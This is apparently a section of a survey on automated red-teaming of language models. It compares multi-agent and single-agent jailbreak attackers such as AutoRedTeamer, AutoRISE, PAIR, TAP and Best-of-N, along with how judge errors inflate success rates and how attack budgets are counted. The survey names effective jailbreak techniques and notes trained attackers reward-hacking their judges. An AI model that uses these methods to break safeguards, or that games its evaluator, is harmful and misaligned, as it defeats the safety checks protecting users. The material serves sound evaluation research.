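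*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses memory to choose among known attacks and divides the work between two agents. The first agent searches recent research for new attacks, writes code for the promising ones, tests them and adds those that work to a library. The second breaks down a testing task, chooses attacks from the library and often applies several to the same request.

The memory has three parts. One stores past test cases with the attacks chosen for them, another keeps each attack's success rate and cost, and the third tracks what the agent has already tried on the current request. On GPT-4o, the framework succeeded on 69% of requests with memory, 43% without it and 12% when it chose attacks at random.

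The version with memory used 16 model calls per request, compared with 24 for the version without it, so extra attempts cannot explain this gain. It found effective attacks sooner because it had a record of what had worked before.

Once the agents had found a good attack, they were not always needed. Zhou and colleagues took the ten most successful combinations of attacks from the framework's memory and tested each on Llama-3.1-70B without an agent choosing which attacks to use. The best, which combined two attacks written by people, succeeded on 83% of requests, compared with 82% for the full framework. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, which was picked as the best of ten on the same benchmark. Still, it suggests that much of the agents' value was in finding a combination that testers could reuse.

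Searching for new attacks helped less. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 75% of requests against Llama-3.1-70B when it used only the attacks people had supplied at the start, and on 78% when it used only attacks the agent had added. The paper reports the result for the full library as 82% in one place and 86% in another, so combining the two sources added either 4 or 8 points over the agent's attacks alone.

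*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier attacker that also discovers strategies automatically. In the AutoRedTeamer comparison, it scored 76% on GPT-4o, higher than AutoRedTeamer, but needed about 60,000 model calls to build its strategies, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer's library. Learning without changing weights can therefore still require many model calls before the first test. *PLAGUE* reports that only the strategies people gave AutoDAN-Turbo at the start seemed to improve its results noticeably.

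### One agent that rewrites the attack program

In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave a coding agent, Claude Code, a program that generates attacks. The method needs neither attack training nor a team of cooperating roles. The agent edits the program, a fixed testing system runs it for five minutes, and the agent reads the results. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. It also records what it tried and why it thinks the result changed.

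A single agent makes all the decisions about how the attack should work, although other models still take part. One writes the attack messages when the program calls it, and three judges vote on each reply. The score that guides the agent is based 60% on success and 10% each on varied wording, novelty, coverage of different harms and coverage of different targets.

Gautam and colleagues ran three versions against GPT-4.1 to find out what the freedom to rewrite the program adds. All three used the same coding agent, starting program, judges and limit of 30 edits. In the first, the agent could change only numerical settings, such as how often the program used each existing attack. In the second, it could also add new attack descriptions. In the third, it could change anything in the program.

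Over the last 13 cycles, the average success rates were 46%, 64% and 79%, respectively. The agent and the testing time were the same, so the differences don't come from a stronger model or a longer run. The two freer versions were much closer in their best cycles, which reached 83% and 85%, so full freedom mainly made good results more consistent. The comparison covered only one target.

The researchers then used AutoRISE to develop two sets of 200 prompts, which they later tested on models not used in development. The two runs required no training, took about 15.4 hours and cost $116 in model calls. Judging was the largest expense.

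AutoRISE's successful attacks were also repetitive, even though its score rewards variety. In the run against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting attacks succeeded only 1–2% of the time. The agent eventually found two new methods that worked better, and these then accounted for 97% of the successful attacks. In the run against easier targets, three of the nine starting methods accounted for 90%.

*AgenticRed* (2026) takes a similar approach but searches for whole attack systems. A language model writes several new systems in each generation, tests them and keeps the best alongside existing designs. The search could produce either a multi-agent framework or a single attacker, so people don't have to choose between them in advance.

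### Cooperation, extra attempts or a stronger model

A framework that beats a single prompted model often uses more attempts and stronger models as well as more roles. The ablations can separate the effects of some of these differences.

Extra attempts alone could explain most of X-Teaming's gain from using more plans, even if the later plans were no better and the models cooperated no more effectively. If ten plans succeed on 70.7% of requests, four independent sets of ten would succeed on 99.3%, assuming all requests were equally hard. The actual result with 40 plans was 97.6%. *PLAGUE* reran X-Teaming with only six target calls per request, and X-Teaming succeeded on 26.5% of requests against o3.

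The strength of the underlying model can matter as much as the entire framework. When Li and colleagues changed only Mastermind's planner, from DeepSeek V3 to Llama 3.3 70B, the framework's success rate against GPT-5 fell from about 65% to about 30%, which is no better than the executor's rate alone in the component test.

PLAGUE gives the best evidence that dividing the work can itself help, because it kept the same attacker model and the same limit on target calls. Its gains on both targets must have come from the added feedback, planning and memory, or from the extra model calls those components need. On o3, the full framework averaged 6.53 calls per request, compared with 3.08 for GOAT, even without counting the scoring of each round. Most of the extra calls went to planning and checking, and the target generated less than one more reply on average.

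Studies of ordinary tasks suggest that adding roles does not always help. *TeamBench* (2026) tested teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier on 155 tasks, using the same model throughout. The full team was not significantly better than one agent on average. The planner added 2.4 points, mainly on hard tasks, but removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In a related test with several models, verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that an automatic grader rejected. An attack framework with such a verifier would often stop early and record an unsuccessful attack as a success.

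*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed TeamBench runs from six models. Teams passed 36.0% of tasks and single agents with the full instructions passed 31.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams had a clearer advantage when the single agent lacked part of the instructions, but even that comparison does not isolate the effect of cooperation, because the amount of computation varied along with the team's structure.

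In another study of ordinary tasks, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), the best three-role team scored 83.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best team without a verifier. The verifier was worth adding only when its model was better at planning than the planner's. Part of the apparent benefit of cooperation may therefore come from a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

In these tasks, a verifier that checks a plan has no more information than the planner had, whereas a verifier in an attack can read the target's reply. This may be why reflection helped so much on o3. But a single attacker can also read the reply, as PAIR does, so feedback does not necessarily require a separate agent.

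None of these attack studies compared a full framework with one prompted model that had the same instructions, memory and total number of model calls. AutoRedTeamer comes close to such a comparison for memory, and AutoRISE does for the freedom to change strategy, but neither compares one agent with several. A direct comparison would need the same underlying model in every role. Otherwise, a framework with a stronger planner or verifier could outperform the single model even if dividing the work didn't help.

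## How judges decide that an attack succeeded

A poor judge can make a weak attack look strong, whether the attacker is one fine-tuned model or several cooperating agents. The problem is worst for jailbreaks, because scoring them requires reading the replies, and researchers with thousands of replies usually use another model to do this.

### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and measure it equally well. As an example of estimating different quantities, they describe a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The new treatment would probably look better even if it did nothing. Judging one attack by the best of 392 replies and another by a single reply is the same mistake.

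Measurement can go wrong before the judging starts if the requests are not harmful. The 160 requests in Chouldechova and colleagues' repeated-sampling test include one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no provider seems to forbid. They found that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. A target that answers the others may be working as intended, yet each answer counts as a successful attack.

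A judge can also make one target look more vulnerable than another while being equally accurate on both. Suppose an attack really succeeds on 50% of requests against each target, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On target A, it accepts 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures. On target B, it accepts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures. The reported success rate is then 46% for A and 60% for B, although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones but rarely made that mistake with other models.

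### How judge errors change the success rate

For one attempt per request, the effect of a judge's errors follows from a short formula:

observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that it accepts.

Suppose an attack really succeeds on 10% of requests and the judge recognises 90% of those successes. Those recognised successes add 9 percentage points to the observed success rate. If the judge also counts 5% of the failures as successes, these add 4.5 points and the observed rate is 13.5%. If it counts 30% of the failures as successes, the observed rate is 36%.

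In this example, a third of the successes recorded by the judge with the 5% false-positive rate are false, because nine attacks fail for every one that succeeds. With the 30% rate, three-quarters are false. False positives therefore matter most when the target is well defended, while missed successes matter more when most attacks succeed. If the true success rate were 80%, the judge with the 5% false-positive rate would report 73%.

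*ATTCK-R* (2026), which introduces a multi-turn attack, estimates that its judge accepted about 12% of failures and missed about 15% of successes, and concludes that its success rates are off by about 2.5 points. But the size of the error depends on the true success rate, and with this judge it stays within 2.5 points only for true rates between about 35% and 54%. A true rate of 10% would be measured as 19%, and a true rate of 90% as 78%.

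A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This correction turns the 36% above back into 10%, but it is sensitive to the judge's error rates. If the judge accepts 25% of failures rather than 30%, the same 36% implies a true rate of about 17%. The error rates must also be measured on replies like the ones being judged. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

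### How repeated attempts multiply false successes

With ASR@K, every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mark a failure as a success. If it does so for 2% of failures and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on about 64% of requests when given 50 attempts at each (1 − 0.98^50).

In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. A judge may repeatedly misread replies to one request and never misread replies to another, which would bring the total below 64%. But the attack still searches for replies that the judge will accept, including those it accepts by mistake.

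*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how reliable judges are on replies selected in this way. The researchers attacked four open models and used one judge to pick out the replies that looked harmful. People labelled 6,642 of those replies, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

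The first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to classify, so the result does not mean that judges do no better than chance on ordinary replies. But the remaining replies determine the success rate, so high accuracy on a mixed sample gives little assurance that the rate is correct.

Best-of-N was the attack most exposed to this problem. It sends many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards. They suggest collecting several accepted replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, which makes a false success less likely but requires more calls to the target model.

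### From missing refusals to useful answers

Early studies often used keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains nothing from a list of refusal phrases. This takes little computation and anyone can repeat it, but a reply can lack those phrases and still not help the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a 43% success rate that Yong and colleagues had reported for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

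They designed StrongREJECT to measure how useful the reply is. A model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. If a reply that does not refuse is rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is their average, 0.625. A reply that does not refuse also scores 0 if it gets the lowest rating on both.

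Souly and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching scored replies 0.484 too high on average, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 too high. Keyword matching also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. One reason is that many jailbreaks also make the target less capable, so it stops refusing but gives a worse answer.

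### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 AdvBench requests for each. They scored the results with keyword matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions, and counted a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a success. The table shows success rates averaged across the three models for four of the attacks and for the unchanged requests.

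| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception, which uses fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Of the eight attacks, translation ranked first when success was judged by keyword matching and last when it was judged by the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. None of those replies helped with the request, but they contained no refusal phrases either.

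Compared with the StrongREJECT instructions, the fine-tuned classifier gave higher scores to translation and PAIR but much lower scores to persuasion and fiction, so no single correction would make the three columns agree. A researcher could therefore make almost any of these attacks look effective or ineffective by choosing the judge.

Changing the number of attempts could reverse a ranking even with the same judge. On Vicuna, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds. The researchers then limited each attack to five replies, which left the rewriting attack with only one search. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Because the rewriting attack lost both replies and starting points, the study does not show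 how much each mattered.

In another test, Llama 2 received each request 100 times without any attack. Every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, for a success rate of 100% by keyword matching. The StrongREJECT instructions gave 50%, and a rough manual check gave 42%. Some of the extra successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. With a single reply per request, all three methods had given Llama 2 a success rate of zero, so its apparent safety depended at least partly on asking only once.

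The study gives stronger evidence that judges disagree than about which one is right. Nobody checked the accuracy of Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT instructions, and Souly and colleagues' validation used a different model. Qwen3-30B also helped guide PAIR and write the persuasive messages, which may have raised the scores of both attacks. The researchers did not fully document which replies each judge received. They ran the full experiment only once, with 50 requests, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, although the gap for translation is far too large for that.

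### How accurate the better judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. Only the first set included refusals. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, was the most accurate on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It mistook 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set for successes, and 3.9% in the second. StrongREJECT came second, at 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES's developers created one of the sets, which may have given it an advantage there, but it was also the most accurate on the other.

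Judges that gave a single overall verdict did worse. JailbreakBench's judge correctly classified 85.5% of the replies in the set without refusals, but 35% of the replies it marked as successes were failures. Only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge could reach 78% accuracy by marking every reply as a failure.

The HarmBench classifier, which the Jailbreak-R1, AdvGRPO and MJ studies used, tends to overcount successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared its verdicts with human labels on 596 replies. The classifier identified 97.4% of the successes, but 16.5% of the replies it accepted were failures, so it would overstate the number of successes by about 17%. Three general chat models acting as judges identified between 6% and 65% of the successes in the same replies. Replacing one chat model with another could therefore change the measured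 success rate about tenfold.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, chose a stricter judge for its leaderboard of jailbreak resistance. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, gave each reply graded scores for compliance, relevance and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. An attack succeeded only if the reply passed a threshold on all three. Compared with human labels on 600 attempts, the judge counted only 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of successes.

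If those error rates held everywhere, the judge would overstate true success rates below about 9% and understate higher ones. A true rate of 1% would appear as 3%, and a true rate of 60% as 47%. But the error rates varied by subject, with the judge missing 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

The judge's misses matter because the leaderboard counts only attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in a subject. If the judge missed the same share of biology successes for every attack, an attack that always worked would score 67% and not qualify. The share must vary, because the testers found ten qualifying biology attacks on one model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the misses may make a target with no qualifying attacks look stronger than it is.

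### How many apparent successes survive a second look

One way to reduce the computation is to use a fast judge during the attack and check only the apparent successes more carefully. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) did this when testing Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with HackAgent, an open-source tool that runs existing attacks automatically. Five judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the reply was harmful.

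The panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 apparent successes, or 47%. The confirmed share ranged from 15.5% for PAIR against Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for TAP against Fable 5.1. TAP, a method related to PAIR, explores several lines of attack and drops the weak ones.

The two attacks on Opus 4.8 show how much this can affect a comparison. Working back from Franco's figures, the fast judge had accepted about 49% of PAIR's attempts and 16% of TAP's, which would make PAIR look three times as effective. After the panel's review, PAIR's success rate was 7.7% and TAP's was 8.5%. PAIR covered fewer kinds of request than TAP, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The fast judge seems to have been much easier for PAIR to mislead than for TAP.

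The success rate also depended on the required number of votes. The next table shows the combined success rates for TAP and persuasive rewording, the two attacks that Franco ran in full on all three targets.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
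| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 was the most resistant target under every rule. Opus 4.8 was the least resistant if one vote was enough, but Fable 5.1 was the least resistant if three or more judges had to agree. Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the comparison between targets is not exact.

One of the five judges accepted only 20.0% of the apparent successes, while the other four accepted between 58.3% and 66.5%. In an earlier panel of three, one member accepted 99–100% of the apparent successes and, according to Franco, effectively decided the vote alone.

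The panel reviewed only replies that the fast judge had accepted, so it could remove false successes but not recover missed ones. In the TAP run against Fable 5.1, the attacking model scored its own attempts. It may have been accurate about the successes it claimed while missing others, so the 93.8% for that run does not prove that it was a better judge.

People did not check the panel's verdicts on a large scale. Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed replies began like refusals or educational warnings before supplying the requested content, so a judge that read only the opening would have counted them as failed attacks.

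### How judge errors enter each design

A fine-tuned attacker can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes during training. Suppose ten attempts at the same request all fail, but the judge wrongly accepts one. That attempt scores above the average of the ten, so training reinforces it. If the judge's false-positive rate is 2%, about 18% of groups of ten failed attempts would contain at least one false success.

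A judge's random mistakes should mostly cancel out over many groups. A consistent mistake is more dangerous because the attacker can learn to cause it, which researchers call reward hacking. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defenses against adaptive attacks, describes a trained attacker that raised its score without exposing a real weakness in the defense.

In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) looked for failed attacks that the judge had counted as successes while an attacker model was being trained at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes counted an attack as successful when the reply broke a different rule from the one under attack. The researchers used the judge's written explanations to pick out 274 suspicious cases, and one researcher confirmed that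 the attack had missed its goal in all of them. Because the researchers selected cases that looked like errors, the 274 cases do not show how common such errors were.

A replacement judge called Jev rejected 223 of the 274 false successes, or 81.4%. A judge that rejected everything would have scored 100% on this test, but in a larger sample Jev rejected only about a third of all the successes that Opus had recorded. Jev therefore seemed to pick out the false ones, although the study did not test how many genuine successes it would also reject.

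Another model, Laya, was trained on Opus's verdicts and agreed with them 92.3% of the time. This high agreement is weak evidence that either model is accurate, because Laya may have learned Opus's mistakes too.

Liu and colleagues also caution that a judge's mistake does not prove that the attacker learned to exploit it. A false-positive rate that rises during training would be stronger evidence. There is no such measurement for any of the trained attackers described earlier, so it is unclear how much of their improvement is reward hacking.

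The choice of reward probably affects how much reward hacking occurs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more reward hacking in early versions that trained on one goal with a single automatic detector. It reports no significant examples after the switch to varied goals and model judges. Several things changed at once, so the judges may not account for all of the improvement.

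Multi-agent frameworks, and prompted single attackers such as PAIR, are more likely to run into judge errors during the attack. If the in-loop evaluator mistakes a failure for a success, the attack stops early, and a different final judge may record a failure that more attempts could have turned into a success. If the evaluator misses a success, the attack keeps querying the target, which may start refusing again.

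These errors are common. In HackAgent, PAIR stopped as soon as the fast judge accepted a reply, but the panel rejected 84.5% of those apparent successes on Opus 4.8. In a test by Feng and colleagues, a second judge accepted only 61.6% of the conversations that one attacker had ended as successes, and 51.6% of the other attacker's.

X-Teaming and ATTCK-R use the same judge to guide an attack and to score it. This makes the final score look better, because any reply the judge wrongly rates as a success still counts. A separate final judge removes this advantage. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) recommends the same precaution for trained attackers. The paper tests its attacker with a judge that had not supplied the reward and also compares the scores with human ratings.

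A separate judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and when all the other judges misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too. Adding judges therefore cannot replace a human check on some of the replies.

Errors caused by a bad judge are also easier to fix in a framework of cooperating agents than in a fine-tuned attacker. Replacing the framework's evaluator improves the next run, unless the framework has stored false successes in its memory. A fine-tuned attacker keeps what it learned from a bad judge until someone retrains it.

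### Grading severity instead of counting successes

A yes-or-no verdict counts a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as the same success. Graded scores such as StrongREJECT's keep some of that difference, but researchers lose it again if they count every score above 0.5 as a success, since 0.55 and 1.0 then count equally. An average score does not show whether a few replies were very harmful or many were slightly harmful.

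StrongREJECT also does not measure whether a reply is correct or how much damage it could do. Wrong instructions can score highly if they are specific and convincing, and a perfect answer to a minor request scores as highly as a perfect answer to a catastrophic one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that tries to measure the danger directly. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four ratings:

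- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

The sum of the ratings sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example if no fix is available soon. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other ratings.

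Severity can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been severe before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects it. A judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot make this distinction, which depends on what other tools can do.

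The scale grades a jailbreak technique, whereas ASR counts the requests on which an attack succeeds. An attacker with diversity loss may succeed on hundreds of requests with one technique, which would give it a high ASR but give a developer using the scale one broad jailbreak to grade and fix. An attacker with a lower ASR might find several different jailbreaks, including a more serious one.

The scale cannot yet replace ASR for comparing automated attackers. It covers only cybersecurity, and its ratings require expert judgment, which would be slow and expensive for thousands of replies. Testers would also still need success rates to rate breadth, so an automatic judge's errors could affect the severity level too. It would be more practical to have an automatic judge find the apparent successes, group those that use the same technique, and ask experts to grade one confirmed example from each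 group on the scale.

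## What attacks cost when budgets are matched

A success rate doesn't account for the resources the attacker used, even if the judge is perfect. The ranking of attacks can change with the budget, as it did when Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five replies.

### Eleven attacks under one limit

He and colleagues limited each of 11 attacks to 100 calls to the target model per request. Three are sets of templates that people wrote in advance. A fourth, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request and keeps trying. The other seven, including PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, use a language model to write or revise the messages. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two open GPT-OSS models and GPT-4o.

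The main result for each attack is a budget curve, which gives the success rate within B target calls (ASR@B) for every B from 1 to 100. The curve never falls as B increases, and its shape shows whether successes come early or late.

He and colleagues also report average target calls. A request that succeeds at the seventh call counts as 7, and one that never succeeds counts as the full limit. If an attack succeeds on three requests at calls 2, 4 and 10 and fails on a fourth, the average is (2 + 4 + 10 + 100) ÷ 4 = 29. A few failures can therefore outweigh many quick successes. The average is also the area above the budget curve:

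average target calls = (1 − ASR@0) + (1 − ASR@1) + … + (1 − ASR@(B − 1))

Here ASR@0 is zero, because no attack succeeds before its first call.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two attacks depended on where the researchers stopped counting.

| Attack | Success after 5 calls | Success after 100 calls | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% | 16.2 |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% | 27.4 |

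TAP is the better choice for a tester limited to few calls. Best-of-N starts slowly but keeps finding new successes and overtakes TAP, though it still uses more calls on average.

Best-of-N's final lead is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against relying on small gaps at a single budget. But the same reversal appeared on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench, when they averaged results over all five targets. TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% at five calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% at 100. The reversal did not occur against GPT-4o on the first set of requests, where TAP still led 85.0% to 54.5% at 100 calls.

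Some of the late successes may be false, because Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to judge errors, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found. He and colleagues checked whether the choice of requests affected their curves, but not whether the judge's errors did.

CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, more than six of the seven model-driven attacks achieved with up to 100 target calls. It needed no calls to an attacker model, although this doesn't count the time people spent writing the templates. In a separate test with a different judge, the same templates succeeded on 33% of requests against GPT-5 and 11% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed attacks may succeed with few calls mainly against older or weaker targets.

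### Why no model-driven attack was cheap in both kinds of call

He and colleagues counted attacker calls separately. The next table shows what six attacks needed to succeed on 60% of JailbreakBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. A seventh, AutoDAN, never reached 60%.

| Attack | Target calls allowed per request | Average attacker calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
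| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 |

The figure for target calls is a limit, while the figure for attacker calls is an average. PAIR writes a new message for each target call, but its attacker figure can be lower because many requests succeed before reaching the limit.

An attacker can test a draft by sending it to the target or by checking it first. PAIR sends its drafts and uses the refusals to improve them. ReNeLLM has a filter review each draft and rewrites rejected ones before sending anything to the target. This saves target calls but uses many attacker calls. The trade-off remained at a 90% success rate, where ReNeLLM needed 4 target calls and 30.3 attacker calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed 82 and 20.0. The attacker calls don't include the filter's work, so ReNeLLM uses more computation than these figures show.

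Checking a draft is worthwhile only if the check predicts how the target will respond. ReNeLLM's filter instead checks whether the rewritten request is still harmful. He and colleagues left this filter out of their own attack, ReCode. With 20 target calls, ReCode succeeded on an average of 81.0% of requests across five targets and made 7.0 attacker calls per request. Adding the filter back lowered the success rate to 77.6% and raised the attacker calls to 19.0. A multi-agent framework whose checker reviews every draft could waste calls in the same way.

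The study does not provide enough evidence to choose between the two designs, because it includes no attackers trained by reinforcement learning, such as SEMA or Jailbreak-R1, and no multi-turn attacks, such as X-Teaming.

Adding a trained attacker would raise the question of how to count its training. He and colleagues counted AutoDAN-Turbo's practice attacks toward its limit of 100 target calls, although its developers had let it use tens of thousands of model calls to build its strategies. Under the same rule, every reply a trained attacker learned from would count toward its limit. *SEMA* reports 34,944 attack plans during reinforcement learning. At seven messages per plan, that is about 245,000 replies, or roughly 49 per request if a tester later runs 5,000 requests.

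But those replies came from a Llama model on the researchers' own machines. Training uses up scarce access only when the attacker trains against the commercial model it will later test.

### Target calls or total computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue for measuring the total computation of an attack instead. They count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a model performs. For each model involved, the estimate is:

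operations ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. The total includes computation by the target, the attacker and the judge, plus extra steps for attacks such as GCG that need access to the target's weights. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against this total, which gives a curve like He and colleagues' budget curve but with computation on the horizontal axis. From it they read how much computation an attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

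| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Success after ten attempts | Trillions of operations to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |

PAIR had a slightly higher success rate than the templates, but it used about 70% more computation to reach the halfway point. GCG used about ten times as much computation as PAIR.

The ranking of the attacks by compute is more trustworthy than the reported amounts. The judge has 8 billion parameters and typically reads at least 1,800 tokens, so by the formula a single verdict should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than the reported total for the templates.

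Measuring an attack's budget in computation covers everything the attack uses and does not depend on hardware speed. Computation can be converted into energy or money, and the total could include training. Counting only calls to the target gives the same budget to an attack that runs a small model once per message and one that runs a large model six times per message.

Commercial models' computation is secret, and He and colleagues also object that different kinds of computation are not interchangeable. A provider sees only the calls to its own model, so two attacks that use the same amount of computation may run very different risks of detection.

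Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. Target calls measure how much access an attack needs, which matters to a provider trying to stop it. Computation is closer to what a tester pays. Target calls alone are not enough for choosing between a fine-tuned attacker and a framework, because they leave out the heavy computation that the attacker needs for training and the framework needs for planning and checking.

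Counting tokens is a practical compromise, since commercial providers usually charge by the token, but it can reverse the ranking that counting calls gives. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reruns published attacks in a common system, lists PAIR among the attacks that use the most tokens per request and ReNeLLM among those that use fewer. In He and colleagues' count, ReNeLLM made more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR. PAIR's calls may be longer, because its attacker rereads its earlier attempts. The two studies also used different settings, with *Jailbreak Foundry* keeping the budget from each attack's original paper. A tester therefore needs both counts, because calls matter if the provider limits access and tokens matter if the bill is the main concern.

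### Estimating a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring a full budget curve takes many attempts. Trying each of HarmBench's 159 standard requests 1,000 times would take 159,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABER, a method that estimates the result from 100 attempts per request.

For the hardest requests, the observed success rate is a poor guide to the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. If a request has never succeeded in 100 attempts, its observed rate is zero, so a calculation based on that rate predicts that it will never succeed. But its real chance might be one in 500, in which case it would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 tries.

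SABER instead assumes that the chance of success varies smoothly from one request to another, following a beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The method has three steps:

1. Try each request *n* times and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that best explain those counts, allowing for luck.
3. Use α to estimate how quickly the remaining failures will disappear.

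The last step uses this formula, where *N* is the larger number of attempts:

estimated ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 80% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 multiplies the 20% failure rate by (100 ÷ 1,000)^0.4, or about 0.4. The estimated failure rate is then 8%, and the success rate 92%. With a larger α, the failure rate would fall faster.

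Across 12 combinations of attacker, target and judge, SABER's estimates of the success rate after 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. SABER's largest error was about six points. It can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. It predicted that Jailbreak-R1 would need 382 attempts to reach 95% against Llama 3.1 8B, and the actual number was 320.

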